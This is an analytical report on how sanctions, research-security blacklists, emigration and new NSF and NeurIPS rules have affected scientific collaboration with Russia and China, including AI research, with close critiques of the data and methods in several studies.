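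Alexander Nozik, a physicist at MIPT, told the news service Science|Business in early 2024 that US sanctions had blocked all research collaboration with his institute and stopped it from buying American hardware and software. He said his private GitHub account had also been suspended. Working for a listed institution does not put a person on the list, and GitHub generally serves users in Russia, so the suspension may have gone further than the sanctions required.

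### Half the papers, the same international share

Zhang and colleagues count 6,265 Russian papers in Web of Science journals in January 2022 and 3,282 two years later, a fall of 48%. But the share with a foreign co-author varied between 37% and 47% during 2022 and then stayed near 40%. They conclude that Russian science in general is not isolated and that its decline is mainly due to domestic policy.

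The share of Russian papers with foreign co-authors can stay the same while their number falls sharply, if domestic papers decline at the same rate. At 40%, 6,265 papers would include about 2,500 with foreign co-authors, and 3,282 would include about 1,300, a drop of nearly half. The article's monthly counts of international papers show a similar drop, from 1,451 in April 2022 to 791 in April 2024, although the text appears to swap the two years.

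The stable international share counts against the withdrawal of foreign partners as the only cause of the decline. If they had halved their papers with Russians while domestic research carried on as before, the share would have fallen to about 26%. Something must have reduced purely Russian papers too. Zhang and colleagues point to departmental cuts, repression and the departure of leading researchers. But sanctions can also reduce domestic output, because a laboratory that can't import a spare part publishes less whether or not it has a foreign partner. In March 2022 the Russian government also suspended its requirement to publish in internationally indexed journals, so some authors may have moved to Russian journals that aren't included in the count.

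Many joint papers from 2023 came from projects that began before the invasion, as Science|Business noted, so the international share may have stayed high partly because those projects were still finishing. When emigrants keep writing with former colleagues, papers that would have been domestic also count as international, as happened in Iran. But indexes take months to add new papers, so the most recent monthly totals probably exaggerate the fall in output.

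The average hides large differences between fields. Collaboration collapsed in particle physics, which depends on shared facilities and agreements between states, but held up in pure mathematics and astronomy. Ding (2026) found in *Frontlines and faultlines* that, among scholars who stayed in Russia, Germany's share of collaborations in materials science fell from 16.2% in 2014–2021 to 10.5% after 2022. The American share in physics and astronomy stayed at 14.6%, but that analysis excludes papers with more than 100 authors, and therefore much of the work at CERN. Mathematics is probably a better guide to AI research than particle physics is, because AI research doesn't need particle accelerators.

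### Is China's share 7% or 22%?

Chinese researchers co-authored 7.4% of Russian papers in 2023, according to Clarivate data in Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war* (2024). Orlova puts the Chinese share at 22% by 2026. The share would have tripled in three years if both figures measured the same thing.

The 7.4% and 22% figures probably have different denominators. The 7.4% is a share of everything Russians published, including purely domestic work. Orlova doesn't specify a denominator, but 22% fits a share of internationally co-authored papers. In the Clarivate data, about a third of Russian output had foreign co-authors, and 7.4% of the total is about 22% of that third. If the international share were 40%, the result would be about 19%. This is an inference, because the figures come from different databases and years, but it is more plausible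 than a sudden tripling.

China became Russia's largest research partner mainly because other countries' shares fell. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of Russian output involving American partners fell from 10.1% to 6.7% and the German share fell from 10% to 5.4%, while China's rose only from 7.1% to 7.4%. Science|Business counted 3,538 joint papers with China in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, though it expected late entries to add a few hundred to the 2023 figure. The relationship matters much less to China, where about 0.4% of research output involves Russia.

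Agreements have grown faster than papers. Orlova reports that Moscow State University has signed more than 80 agreements on joint projects since the war began. MIPT has more than 35, focused on AI, quantum technology and materials science. Skoltech works with Tsinghua University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is itself on the Pentagon's research-security list. In December 2025, four Skoltech scientists won joint Russian–Chinese grants for research in medicine and AI. Universities can sign agreements without doing much afterwards, so these numbers are weak evidence of research. But China also supplies equipment and access to laboratories, which a listed institute may need more than co-authors.

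The turn towards China is clearer in some technical fields. In engineering, China's share of collaborations by scholars who stayed in Russia rose from 1.4% to 12.9% over roughly a decade, according to Ding. Much of that increase may have come before 2022, because Chinese collaboration was growing worldwide.

### How many scientists left?

*Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* (Subbotin and Aref, 2021) used 2.4 million papers from 1996 to 2020 to track researchers moving between countries. It found that Russia had a net loss of researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s, but that arrivals and departures were roughly equal shortly before the war. A large net loss after 2022 would therefore be a change from the pre-war pattern.

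Estimates of that loss differ widely because they measure different things. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* uses ORCID, a register of researchers' online profiles. Lovakov's *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian-affiliated researchers* (2025) tracks authors through Scopus, while Ding tracks them through OpenAlex, a free index of research.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts | Period |
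|---|---|---|---|
| Novaya Gazeta Europe, staff lists | at least 270 | Academics at leading universities whose departure reporters confirmed | February 2022 to August 2023 |
| Novaya Gazeta Europe, ORCID | at least 2,500 | Changes in online profiles, with an allowance for late updates | 2022–2023 |
| Orlova | 6,000–10,000 | Preliminary estimates by sociologists | since 2022 |
| Lovakov | about 0.8% of active researchers a year | Departures minus arrivals | 2022–2024 |
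| Ding | over 5,500 | Authors who moved to foreign institutions | 2023 alone |

The smallest and most certain figure for academics who left Russia is 270, from Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile. Its reporters compared the staff pages of ten top universities on the day of the invasion with the same pages in 2023. They found 8,600 missing names, narrowed these down to 2,300 academics and searched online to confirm who had left. The count includes 75 foreigners. It leaves out anyone who moved abroad but kept working for a Russian university, and anyone the reporters could not trace.

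The newspaper's estimate of 2,500 is less reliable. ORCID profiles showed a little over 600 researchers moving to jobs abroad. The reporters raised this to 1,600 because people often wait about a year to update their profiles. They then added 900 people whose profiles had changed in less conclusive ways, such as deleting a Russian job or adding a new country without an employer. The true number could still be higher, since only 20–30% of researchers at major universities such as HSE and MIPT were on ORCID.

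The Moscow Times (2024) reported that this analysis showed 30% of ORCID-registered scholars had left Russia in 2022. That can't be right, because ORCID listed more than 130,000 scientists at Russian institutions, and 30% of them would be about 39,000. The 30% is more likely the share of job-changers who went abroad, up from 10% before the war.

Orlova does not explain how she arrived at her range, and one of the two works she cites for it is her own earlier article. She also says the true scale is virtually impossible to estimate at present.

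Lovakov's method is best suited to measuring brain drain. It assigns researchers to the country that appears most often on their papers, records a move when that country changes, and subtracts arrivals from departures. The result is a net loss of 0.8% a year. Ding's data contain between 230,000 and 270,000 active Russian scholars in each of 2022 and 2023, so the same rate would mean a net loss of about 2,000 people a year, or 6,000 over three years, which is the bottom of Orlova's range. This is only a rough check because the two databases define their populations differently.

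### Testing the figure of 5,500

Ding's estimate for 2023 has several problems, starting with its definition of a departed scholar. The definition in the main text includes only people who published from Russia before 2014 and whose papers from 2014 onwards all list foreign institutions. Read literally, this excludes almost everyone who left because of the war, such as someone who published from Moscow in 2019, fled in 2022 and published from Berlin in 2023.

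The supplement gives a looser rule, which counts a scholar as having left when all of their papers in a given year list only foreign institutions. The Moscow researcher would count as having left under this rule, so it probably produced the 5,500 figure, but the paper does not reconcile the two versions.

The looser rule has a different weakness, which is that it overcounts departures in the last few years of data. Ding wants to count only people who left for good, and can check whether someone who left in 2016 later published from Russia again. But the data end in 2023, so they can't show whether someone who left that year returned. A scholar who spent a year in Germany, published one paper there and went home in 2024 would count as a permanent loss. This overcounting may explain part of the rise that Ding sees from about 2020 and interprets as scholars anticipating the war.

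Other choices lower the estimate. Scholars who keep any Russian affiliation do not count as departed, although some of the 19,477 who listed both a Russian and a foreign institution in 2023 had probably moved. Publication delays also hide recent departures. Ding therefore calls the estimate a conservative lower bound, but because there are errors in both directions, it could be too high or too low.

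The statistical model is even weaker. It fits a line to the number of departures each year and allows the line to jump and change slope in 2014 and again in 2022. Only two years of data, 2022 and 2023, are available to estimate the second jump and the new slope. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the model cannot distinguish a lasting trend from one unusual year. The finding that departures kept accelerating means only that they rose more between 2022 and 2023 than the earlier trend predicted. The supplement's check for publication delays doesn't help, because it reports results only for the 2014 break.

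The model's results are also hard to reconcile with the count. For Russia, the model estimates a jump of 3,294 departures and a change in slope of 2,929 a year. By the paper's equation, the 2022 break added about 9,150 departures in 2023 to what the earlier trend would have produced, far more than the roughly 5,500 total departures the paper reports for that year. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 5,500 figure should not be used as a count of scientists who fled the war.

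The supplement's simpler count of Russian scholars who published anything is more informative. It fell from 283,252 in 2021 to about 232,000 in 2023. That drop of about 51,000 is far larger than any credible estimate of emigration. Most of the missing authors were probably still in Russia, publishing less often or in places the index does not cover.

### AI researchers and software developers

Computer science is among the hardest-hit fields in Lovakov's data, along with mathematics and physics. Novaya Gazeta Europe confirmed the departure of 27 computer scientists from the universities it checked. Of the 270 departures it found across all fields, 160 were from HSE. Boris Feigin, a mathematician at HSE, told T-invariant that the university's computer science faculty, which had developed through work with Yandex, Huawei and Samsung, had suffered a "truly irreparable loss".

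St Petersburg State University lost about half the professors in its Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science during the first year of the war, but no more than a quarter of the students. Students are harder to move at short notice, and some did not want to go. The faculty could therefore still have many talented students but far fewer professors to teach them. Subbotin and Aref cite two older studies. One found that most computer scientists who emigrated from Russia had not returned, and the other found that most moves by mathematicians were temporary. If that difference persists, the losses in computing will last longer than those in mathematics.

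Even so, Russian researchers kept publishing at the leading AI conferences. Skoltech (2026) says its researchers account for around 20% of Russia's contribution to top-ranked AI and machine-learning publications from 2020 to 2025, based on an HSE study of ten conferences. It counts more than 300 such papers between 2020 and 2026, including some at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. This is good evidence that an SDN listing does not by itself keep an institute's researchers out of American-run conferences.

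The 20% share is weak evidence that sanctions did little harm. The period starts two years before the invasion, so the total includes papers from before and after it. The national total may also have shrunk. If HSE lost more researchers than Skoltech did, Skoltech's share would rise even if it published no more papers than before. A yearly count for each university would be far more useful, especially one that compared Skoltech and MIPT with unlisted universities before and after August 2022.

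Probably very few of these papers concern AI safety. If Skoltech's 300 papers are a fifth of the Russian total, the country produced about 1,500 in the period. Silva classified roughly 3% of papers at ten leading conferences as safety papers, and the same proportion in Russia would be about 50 papers. This is a rough guess, and Russian researchers may choose safety topics less often than others do. With so few papers, the departure of a few researchers could end most of this work, even if Russian companies kept building AI models.

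Software developers left in much larger numbers than academics. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left that year and not returned, although most still worked for Russian companies. *The war-induced exodus from Russia* (Zavadskaya, 2023) puts the whole exodus at around 800,000 people by March 2023. Some of the developers could move into AI safety more easily from Armenia or Georgia than from Moscow. But the 100,000 figure includes every kind of IT worker, so it is a poor guide to how many AI specialists left.

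### Why people left, and why some returned

Scientists who left Russia gave a "difficult psychological situation" as their main reason, followed by the threat of political persecution, a lack of prospects and censorship, according to Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers fleeing*. Technological barriers to their work, the reason most directly related to sanctions, came fifth. But sanctions can also cause a lack of prospects, so the ranking may understate their role.

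Mobilisation, which Russia announced in September 2022, explains the second wave of scientists' departures much better than sanctions do. Parliament's defence committee refused to support deferments for scientists. Most of the Western measures were in place by the end of August, but according to T-invariant, few mathematicians had left Moscow State University or the Steklov Institute, a leading mathematics centre in Moscow, by then. More began to leave after the mobilisation announcement. Israel's Weizmann Institute took in about 50 scientists and their families between March and the end of the summer, and another 50 with their families after the announcement.

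Repression was a strong reason to leave from the beginning. More than 9,000 Russian scientists signed an open letter against the war in February 2022, and half of the scientists whose departure Novaya Gazeta Europe confirmed had publicly opposed the war. Orlova reports that security officers still press signatories to withdraw their names. At least 40 scientists are in detention, 14 of them on treason charges, and the justice ministry has labelled 42 "foreign agents". Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born physical scientist in France who helps to run T-invariant, told Science|Business that such prosecutions discourage work with the West.

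The Russian state has also made foreign collaboration harder by law. Since June 2025, researchers in certain fields have needed approval from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, before foreigners can take part in their work. This law came too late to explain the fall in papers by January 2024, but it could reduce joint papers from 2026 onwards. Russia has also declared at least 18 Western universities and academic organisations "undesirable", including Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Orlova, working for one can bring up to five years in prison. A Russian who joined an AI safety group at UC Berkeley could therefore be unable to return home safely, even if US law allowed them to work there.

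Sanctions and boycotts may add to emigration. CISRus' *Russian Scientists Abroad* argues that the prospect of a total boycott gives scientists who have stayed another reason to flee. Most restrictions depend on where a person works, so a physicist who resigns from MIPT and joins a German university escapes nearly all of them. One Russian academic told Novaya Gazeta Europe that scientists were leaving partly out of fear and partly because sanctions had made it harder to get equipment, join projects and publish. Several dozen scientists had deleted their recent Russian jobs from their ORCID profiles.

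A shortage of money may also have contributed to the fall in joint work. Nozik said that Russian science faced a budget squeeze and that the decline might be "more about resources, not about ideology". The mathematicians in T-invariant's report said there was plenty of money for travel but few places to spend it. Both accounts can be true, since mathematics costs much less than experimental physics.

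Orlova argues that sanctions hurt Russia's social sciences and humanities most, and did not weaken its natural sciences or technology because the state and Chinese partners made up for some of the losses. The claim about the social sciences is convincing. HSE, for example, kept only 11 of its 61 double-degree programmes, and many such programmes with Western partners had been in economics, law and international relations. The claim about the natural sciences is much less convincing, because the number of indexed papers halved and physics, mathematics and computer science also suffered losses.

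Orlova describes a significant return to Russia of scientists who faced strong competition for jobs, long security checks and visa restrictions in the West. Some mathematicians, physicists and chemists can still get better working conditions in Russia than abroad. Those who remain abroad may lose seniority. Ding finds that in most host countries Russian emigrants appear less often as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate who led the work. Restrictions can therefore push scientists out of Russia and then make it difficult for them to build a career elsewhere. Orlova gives no number for the returns. If they are common, estimates that count only departures overstate the lasting loss, and Lovakov's net rate should shrink in data from 2025 onwards.

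## What have US blacklists done to research ties with China?

China is under no comprehensive embargo, so Americans may lawfully do most kinds of open research with Chinese universities. The US government instead restricts particular universities and companies by adding them to lists, which have grown much longer since 2019. Joint research shrank over the same years. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (Hu, 2026), a commentary for a Chinese state newspaper, cites a figure from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, that joint papers across all fields fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024. The decline has been much slower than Russia's after 2022.

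China's own research output kept growing. Authors based in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large American publisher of computer science, published in 2025. That was twice their share in 2020.

### Seven universities on the Entity List

*The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, by Lu and Xiao, is the closest thing to a direct study of listing. It uses 361,573 papers, 350,686 of them with more than one author, from seven universities on the Entity List, and sorts them by the country of the lead institution. The universities, better known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have close ties to China's arms industry, though Lu and Xiao call them civilian because the army does not run them. The seven are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at an ordinary Chinese university.

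Papers with American co-authors increased from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, whether a Chinese or an American institution led them. Papers with other Chinese institutions and with partners in other countries, such as France and Russia, kept increasing and peaked in 2023. Harbin Engineering University gained foreign partners especially fast. Lu and Xiao call the American decline "significant" but give no percentage, and they acknowledge that they have not yet measured how much of it the sanctions caused.

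Some of their totals are inconsistent. They compare 203,112 collaborations led by the seven universities with 4,407 led by Americans, as if both were counts of joint US–Chinese papers. But the seven universities led only 249,151 papers in the dataset, and four-fifths of those can't have had an American co-author. The 203,112 figure probably includes papers written entirely within China. The direction of the trend is more reliable than any of these counts.

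The study's comparison with other countries implies that the decline had a cause specific to the United States. The pandemic closed laboratories and borders everywhere, so if it had caused the decline, papers with French and Russian partners should have fallen too. In March 2020, China's government stopped rewarding scientists for publishing in international journals, but that should have affected all foreign partnerships alike.

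It is much less clear that the Entity List caused the decline. The Commerce Department added the two Harbin universities in June 2020 and three more universities in December 2020. Lu and Xiao misdate the Harbin listings to May 2019, which would match the turning point. The other two, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, had been listed since 2001, and their work with Americans grew for more than a decade after that. Given the usual publication delays, the 2020 listings can explain little of a decline that began straight after 2019.

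Other American measures affected the same universities at about the same time. In 2018, the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that mostly investigated scientists of Chinese descent. In May 2020, a presidential proclamation barred many of these universities' graduate students and researchers from entering the country. Zhang's finding that AI partnerships peaked in 2019 also suggests a broader cause, because most Chinese universities were not on the Entity List.

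The different listing dates would allow a better test. If listing reduced collaboration, American co-authorship should have fallen later at the three universities listed in December 2020 than at the two in Harbin. It should not have fallen at Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, whose legal position did not change. If it fell at all seven at the same time, visas, fear of investigation or general mistrust would be a better explanation.

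### Chinese students and the United States

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) measures the overall effect of political tension. It treats everything from 2016 onwards as one event, including Donald Trump's campaign speeches, the tariffs, the China Initiative and rising anti-Chinese feeling. Its data stop in 2019, before five of the Seven Sons were listed, so the results provide almost no evidence about the effect of listing a university.

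They took the public CVs of 129,223 people who began a science or engineering doctorate between 2008 and 2019, and used an algorithm to infer from names who was ethnically Chinese. They then compared how the share who chose the United States changed after 2016 among ethnically Chinese students and among everyone else. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in American universities. They also adjusted for each student's field, starting year and the country of their earlier degree. They made a similar comparison of where 50,890 graduates of American universities took their first job.

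| Outcome for ethnically Chinese people | Average across the whole sample | Change after 2016, compared with others | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a doctorate in the US | 23.9% | −3.5 points | −15% |
| Starts a doctorate in the US, students from top universities | 26.5% | −5.7 points | −21% |
| Starts a doctorate in another English-speaking country | 16.9% | +2.2 points | +13% |
| First job after a US degree is in the US | 85.3% | −3.6 points | −4% |
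| First job after a US degree is in another English-speaking country | 2.6% | +0.8 points | +33% |

The main findings are a 15% fall in enrolment in American doctorates and a 4% fall in staying in the United States after an American degree. The two falls are almost identical in percentage points, but the percentages differ because staying is far more common than going there for a doctorate. The decline was steepest among students from the best universities, who are also the most likely to do important research later.

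Most of the students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries, and the share who enrolled in China did not rise. This is fairly strong evidence that they weren't simply staying home because Chinese universities had improved. Among graduates, however, other English-speaking countries account for only about a quarter of the fall in people taking American jobs. Many of the rest may have gone back to China, where improving salaries and laboratories could have attracted them regardless of the political climate in the United States.

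Flynn and colleagues also estimate that 5,760 Chinese nationals stayed away from American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019. But they assume that about 6,900 would otherwise have entered each year, and 15% of four years' entrants is only about 4,100, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "several thousand". The CVs come from ORCID, whose users publish more and win more grants than other researchers, so the percentages may not hold for students in general.

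They attribute the decline to Chinese students and scientists feeling unwelcome, and cite several pieces of evidence. The decline began in 2016, before the main policies existed. It also appeared among ethnically Chinese people from third countries, whom those policies did not target. Applications and enrolment fell most at universities in Republican-leaning states. Earlier research had found no increase in student visa refusals that could explain the drop. Ethnically Chinese scientists already working in the United States became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing. Scientists in China who had relied on American research saw little or no decline.

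If this explanation is right, narrowing the lists would bring back only some of the lost students. A student who chooses Toronto over Michigan because of the political mood may not know or care which universities the Commerce Department has named. But new lists can deter more students, because each announcement adds to the impression that Chinese scientists are under suspicion.

### Where Chinese AI researchers work

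NCSES data show that most Chinese scientists who earn an American doctorate still stay in the United States. The larger change seems to be that fewer of the best young researchers come. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. This is one person's experience, but it matches the enrolment data and the worldwide decline in Chinese-trained AI specialists that interface noted.

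Conference papers show the same movement. Chinese institutions presented more papers at NeurIPS in 2025 than American ones did, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, according to the tracking project AI World. These counts go by where authors work, so China's lead means that more of the leading work is done there. The counts don't show how many of the authors came back from abroad and how many never left.

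Collaboration between US and Chinese researchers has become rare by some accounts. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, has seen "very few, if any" projects between the two countries. He added that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. No US list forbids such talks in general. A professor who declines an invitation is probably over-complying, though someone who remembers the China Initiative might consider it sensible.

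China's government can also keep AI specialists at home. In March 2026, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that China had reportedly barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country. Regulators were reviewing whether Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company had broken investment rules. The case concerns senior managers and a business deal, so it is weak evidence about travel by ordinary researchers. But it suggests that a safety researcher at a Chinese AI company may have more trouble travelling than one at a university, because the state wants to protect the company's know-how.

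### The Pentagon's list reaches civilian universities

In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University to its research-security list, usually called the Section 1286 list after the part of a 2019 defence law that created it. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) presents the additions as an extension beyond institutions with military links, but Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, dates that extension to 2025. Earlier versions of the list had concentrated on the Seven Sons, military academies and defence laboratories.

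The list now has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Of these, 88 are in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). T-invariant's *New “Undesirables”* reports that the July update also covers 13 Russian universities in their entirety, including Moscow State University and the Higher School of Economics (HSE).

Being on the list also has more serious consequences than it used to. Since the 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025, the Pentagon has been unable to fund basic research that involves a listed institution or uses its equipment. The Pentagon has also warned researchers that working with anyone from a listed institution may harm their chances of getting any federal funding. Nobody faces prosecution for ignoring the warning, but the federal government pays for about half of all research at American universities,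 so few administrators will want to ignore it.

In August the Pentagon gave 30 American universities two weeks to review their foreign partnerships and end any that it considered a problem, or lose funding. The list was not public, but an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that it included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins (*Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026)). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence.

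Kharon makes a serious case for listing the two Shanghai universities. A national laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's materials school worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, while it had research ties with American universities and companies. At least five of the university's schools hold licences for military-quality work. Fudan has a cooperation agreement with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in September 2025 for supplying the Chinese military. Kharon has an interest in finding such links because it sells this kind of information, but its examples are specific enough to check.

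These examples justify concern about particular laboratories, but the Pentagon's restriction applies to the whole university, including a group that tests language models for deception and has never worked with the materials school. T-invariant objects that the spies in recent American cases hid their ties to Chinese institutions. A rule that depends on declared affiliations would not have caught them. The rule can still stop a listed laboratory from learning something useful through an open partnership, but it also blocks a great many harmless partnerships.

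For some Russians, the main effect may be losing an informal way to work with Western universities. HSE staff told T-invariant that they had been doing so as private individuals, without naming their employer. The new wording covers people employed by a listed institution, so leaving its name off a paper may no longer help. Anton Kapustin, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, expects American universities to hesitate before admitting doctoral students who have published with people at listed institutions, because the universities may be unable to pay those students from federal grants.

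Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science at the Quincy Institute, expects American institutions to interpret the list broadly and avoid universities not on it. Both predictions are plausible given how the field reacted to earlier lists, but the July update is too recent for any change to show up in admissions or joint papers.

Other governments have started to make similar decisions. Australia's foreign minister has ordered the closure of a joint science college that the Australian National University ran with Shandong University. The college opened in 2022 with 61 students and had room for 1,200. Chinese researchers who give up on the United States may therefore lose some of the alternatives too.

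### The National Science Foundation's plan

The Pentagon pays for relatively little AI safety research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) matters more to the field because it provides about a quarter of federal funding for basic research at American universities, including much of the funding for academic computer science. On 8 July 2026 the NSF announced, in its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, that it would bar the use of its funds for work with organisations on US restricted-party lists.

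Under the plan, grant money could not pay for research in collaboration with a listed organisation or its employees. The senior people on a grant could not hold a post at such an organisation or take research funding from it while the grant lasted. Universities and senior researchers would have to certify compliance when they applied, and the university would be responsible for finding and stopping any violation before it spent the money.

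NSF used to weigh the risks of each partnership and ask universities to reduce them. It now considers that approach insufficient for listed organisations. The new rule would be simpler to apply, but it would leave no room to argue that a particular project is harmless or would benefit the United States.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to bar researchers from using its grants to work with organizations on twelve restricted-party lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. They include the Entity List, the Treasury's lists and the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, warns its staff that these lists have different legal effects, but NSF would apply the same ban to all of them. If the Pentagon added a university to its list, NSF-funded scientists would have to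 stop working with that university on their grants.

*NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that the Entity List does not prohibit joint research, so it gives NSF no legal basis for a ban. The article is right about the Entity List, since the Commerce Department allows basic research with listed universities. But a funding agency doesn't need export-control law to set conditions on its own grants. The article also discusses three of the lists in detail without mentioning Section 1286, the one Congress designed for research.

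NSF's letter prohibits only collaboration with listed organisations on NSF-funded projects. Early reports made the plan sound broader. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026), which quotes the journal Science, describes a ban on work between every NSF-funded scientist and nearly all Chinese research institutions. Huaqiaowang's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report, notes that some leading institutions, including Tsinghua, are not on the lists. That is a large exception for AI safety, because many highly cited safety papers come from Tsinghua.

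Suppose a professor in California has an NSF grant to study how language models represent falsehoods and a separate grant from a private foundation to study how to monitor the models. She writes papers with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong. Under the plan, he could not take part in the project on falsehoods. He could still work on the monitoring project, as long as she held no post at his university and took no research money from it. A colleague at Tsinghua could join either project. But labs often use the same students and computers for both grants, so a university lawyer might find it easier to advise against working with Shanghai Jiao Tong at all.

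Nobody yet knows exactly what will count as collaboration. Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association of research universities, pointed out that co-authoring a paper does not necessarily mean collaborating. The National Institutes of Health treats co-authorship as one of several signs of prohibited collaboration. If the National Science Foundation does the same, two scientists who did their parts of a paper separately might still be found to have broken the rules.

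As of early December 2026, the plan remains a proposal. NSF received more than 3,000 comments on the first draft of its new grant rules and published a second draft on 28 October. According to FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, the second draft keeps the ban on working with restricted organisations but ties it to named lists. It also protects grant holders' right to attend international conferences where scientists exchange information openly. Comments closed on 27 November. On 4 December, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that research organisations still feared the rules would complicate compliance and discourage useful partnerships.

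In May the White House budget office proposed broader rules for all federal grants, which would restrict work with whole "countries of concern" such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and so would cover Tsinghua too. NSF had planned to align itself with those rules but has dropped that plan for now, according to van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. It intends to wait for the final government-wide version, so the restriction could return.

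The timetable is also uncertain. NSF planned to start the ban in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, but Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* notes that the July letter set no exact date and did not make clear whether the ban would affect existing grants. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page tells staff that NSF has already begun to incorporate the restrictions. A cautious researcher would check the lists before starting a new project, so the plan may reduce collaboration before it takes effect.

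### NeurIPS and the wrong list

The handbook for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, published on 23 March, explicitly tied paper submissions to US sanctions for the first time. The San Diego-based foundation that runs the conference wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

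The handbook linked to a US government search tool that covers many lists. Read literally, the rule excluded every organisation listed in the tool, including the telecoms company Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. It would also have affected their co-authors elsewhere. Huawei had sponsored the conference in earlier years.

The law did not require this, because American publishers may review and print papers by people at companies on the Entity List. NeurIPS had in effect applied the rules for one kind of list to organisations on another. It later blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers.

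Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it unless the conference changed the rule. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott. It said it would no longer accept applications for money to attend NeurIPS, and would support travel to Chinese conferences or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It would also stop counting NeurIPS papers as qualifying work for its funding programmes, though it would still recognise their academic influence when Chinese academic societies assessed them. Caixin reported that two Tencent researchers had turned down senior roles at the conference.

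NeurIPS reversed course four days after the handbook came out. It replaced the link, clarified the rule and apologised "for the alarm and impact", accepting responsibility as an organisation. It said its policy was now consistent with those of the ACM and the IEEE, and with its own earlier policies.

The correction left some restrictions in place. The Wire China describes the remaining list as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, which sounds like the Treasury's SDN list. If so, the description is incomplete, because the SDN list also includes universities such as Skoltech. The reversal addressed the complaint of Chinese companies on the Entity List, but authors at an SDN-listed university may still have to ask whether they are welcome.

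In April, after NeurIPS had apologised and withdrawn the rule that provoked the boycott, CAST still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements when it assessed scientists. A Chinese researcher who stayed away for that reason was therefore responding to pressure from China. A scientist involved in one Chinese AI conference said CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organisers of such conferences to discuss how to make them more competitive.

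### Huawei's reviewers in 2019

The IEEE, the engineering society that had clashed with the Treasury over Iranian papers, went through a similar episode seven years earlier. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors, although those employees could still submit papers and attend conferences. Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended its ties with the IEEE's communications society. The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

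The IEEE's decision to restrict reviewers was easier to understand than the NeurIPS handbook's restriction on authors. Reviewers see technical work before it is public, and sending unpublished technology to a listed company can require a licence, though sending a manuscript meant for publication does not. Authors send information to the conference and receive mainly reviewers' comments in return, so there was even less for export controls to restrict.

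In both cases an American organisation went further than the law required and backed down within days. Government guidance settled the matter in 2019, and most of the damage was to the IEEE's reputation in China. In 2026 the Chinese response continued after the organisation backed down. China had more leverage by then, because its institutions supplied more NeurIPS papers than any other country's, and its scientific bodies were already looking for reasons to build up domestic conferences. If a conference organiser makes the same mistake again, it will probably be harder to undo.

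### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

The evidence from the spring consists of researchers' own accounts. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair at NeurIPS, a senior role in the review process, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect" at home and damage their careers. Another researcher was still undecided in April, partly because his co-authors worked in different countries and companies and had different priorities. Papers were not due until May, so some of these people may have changed their minds.

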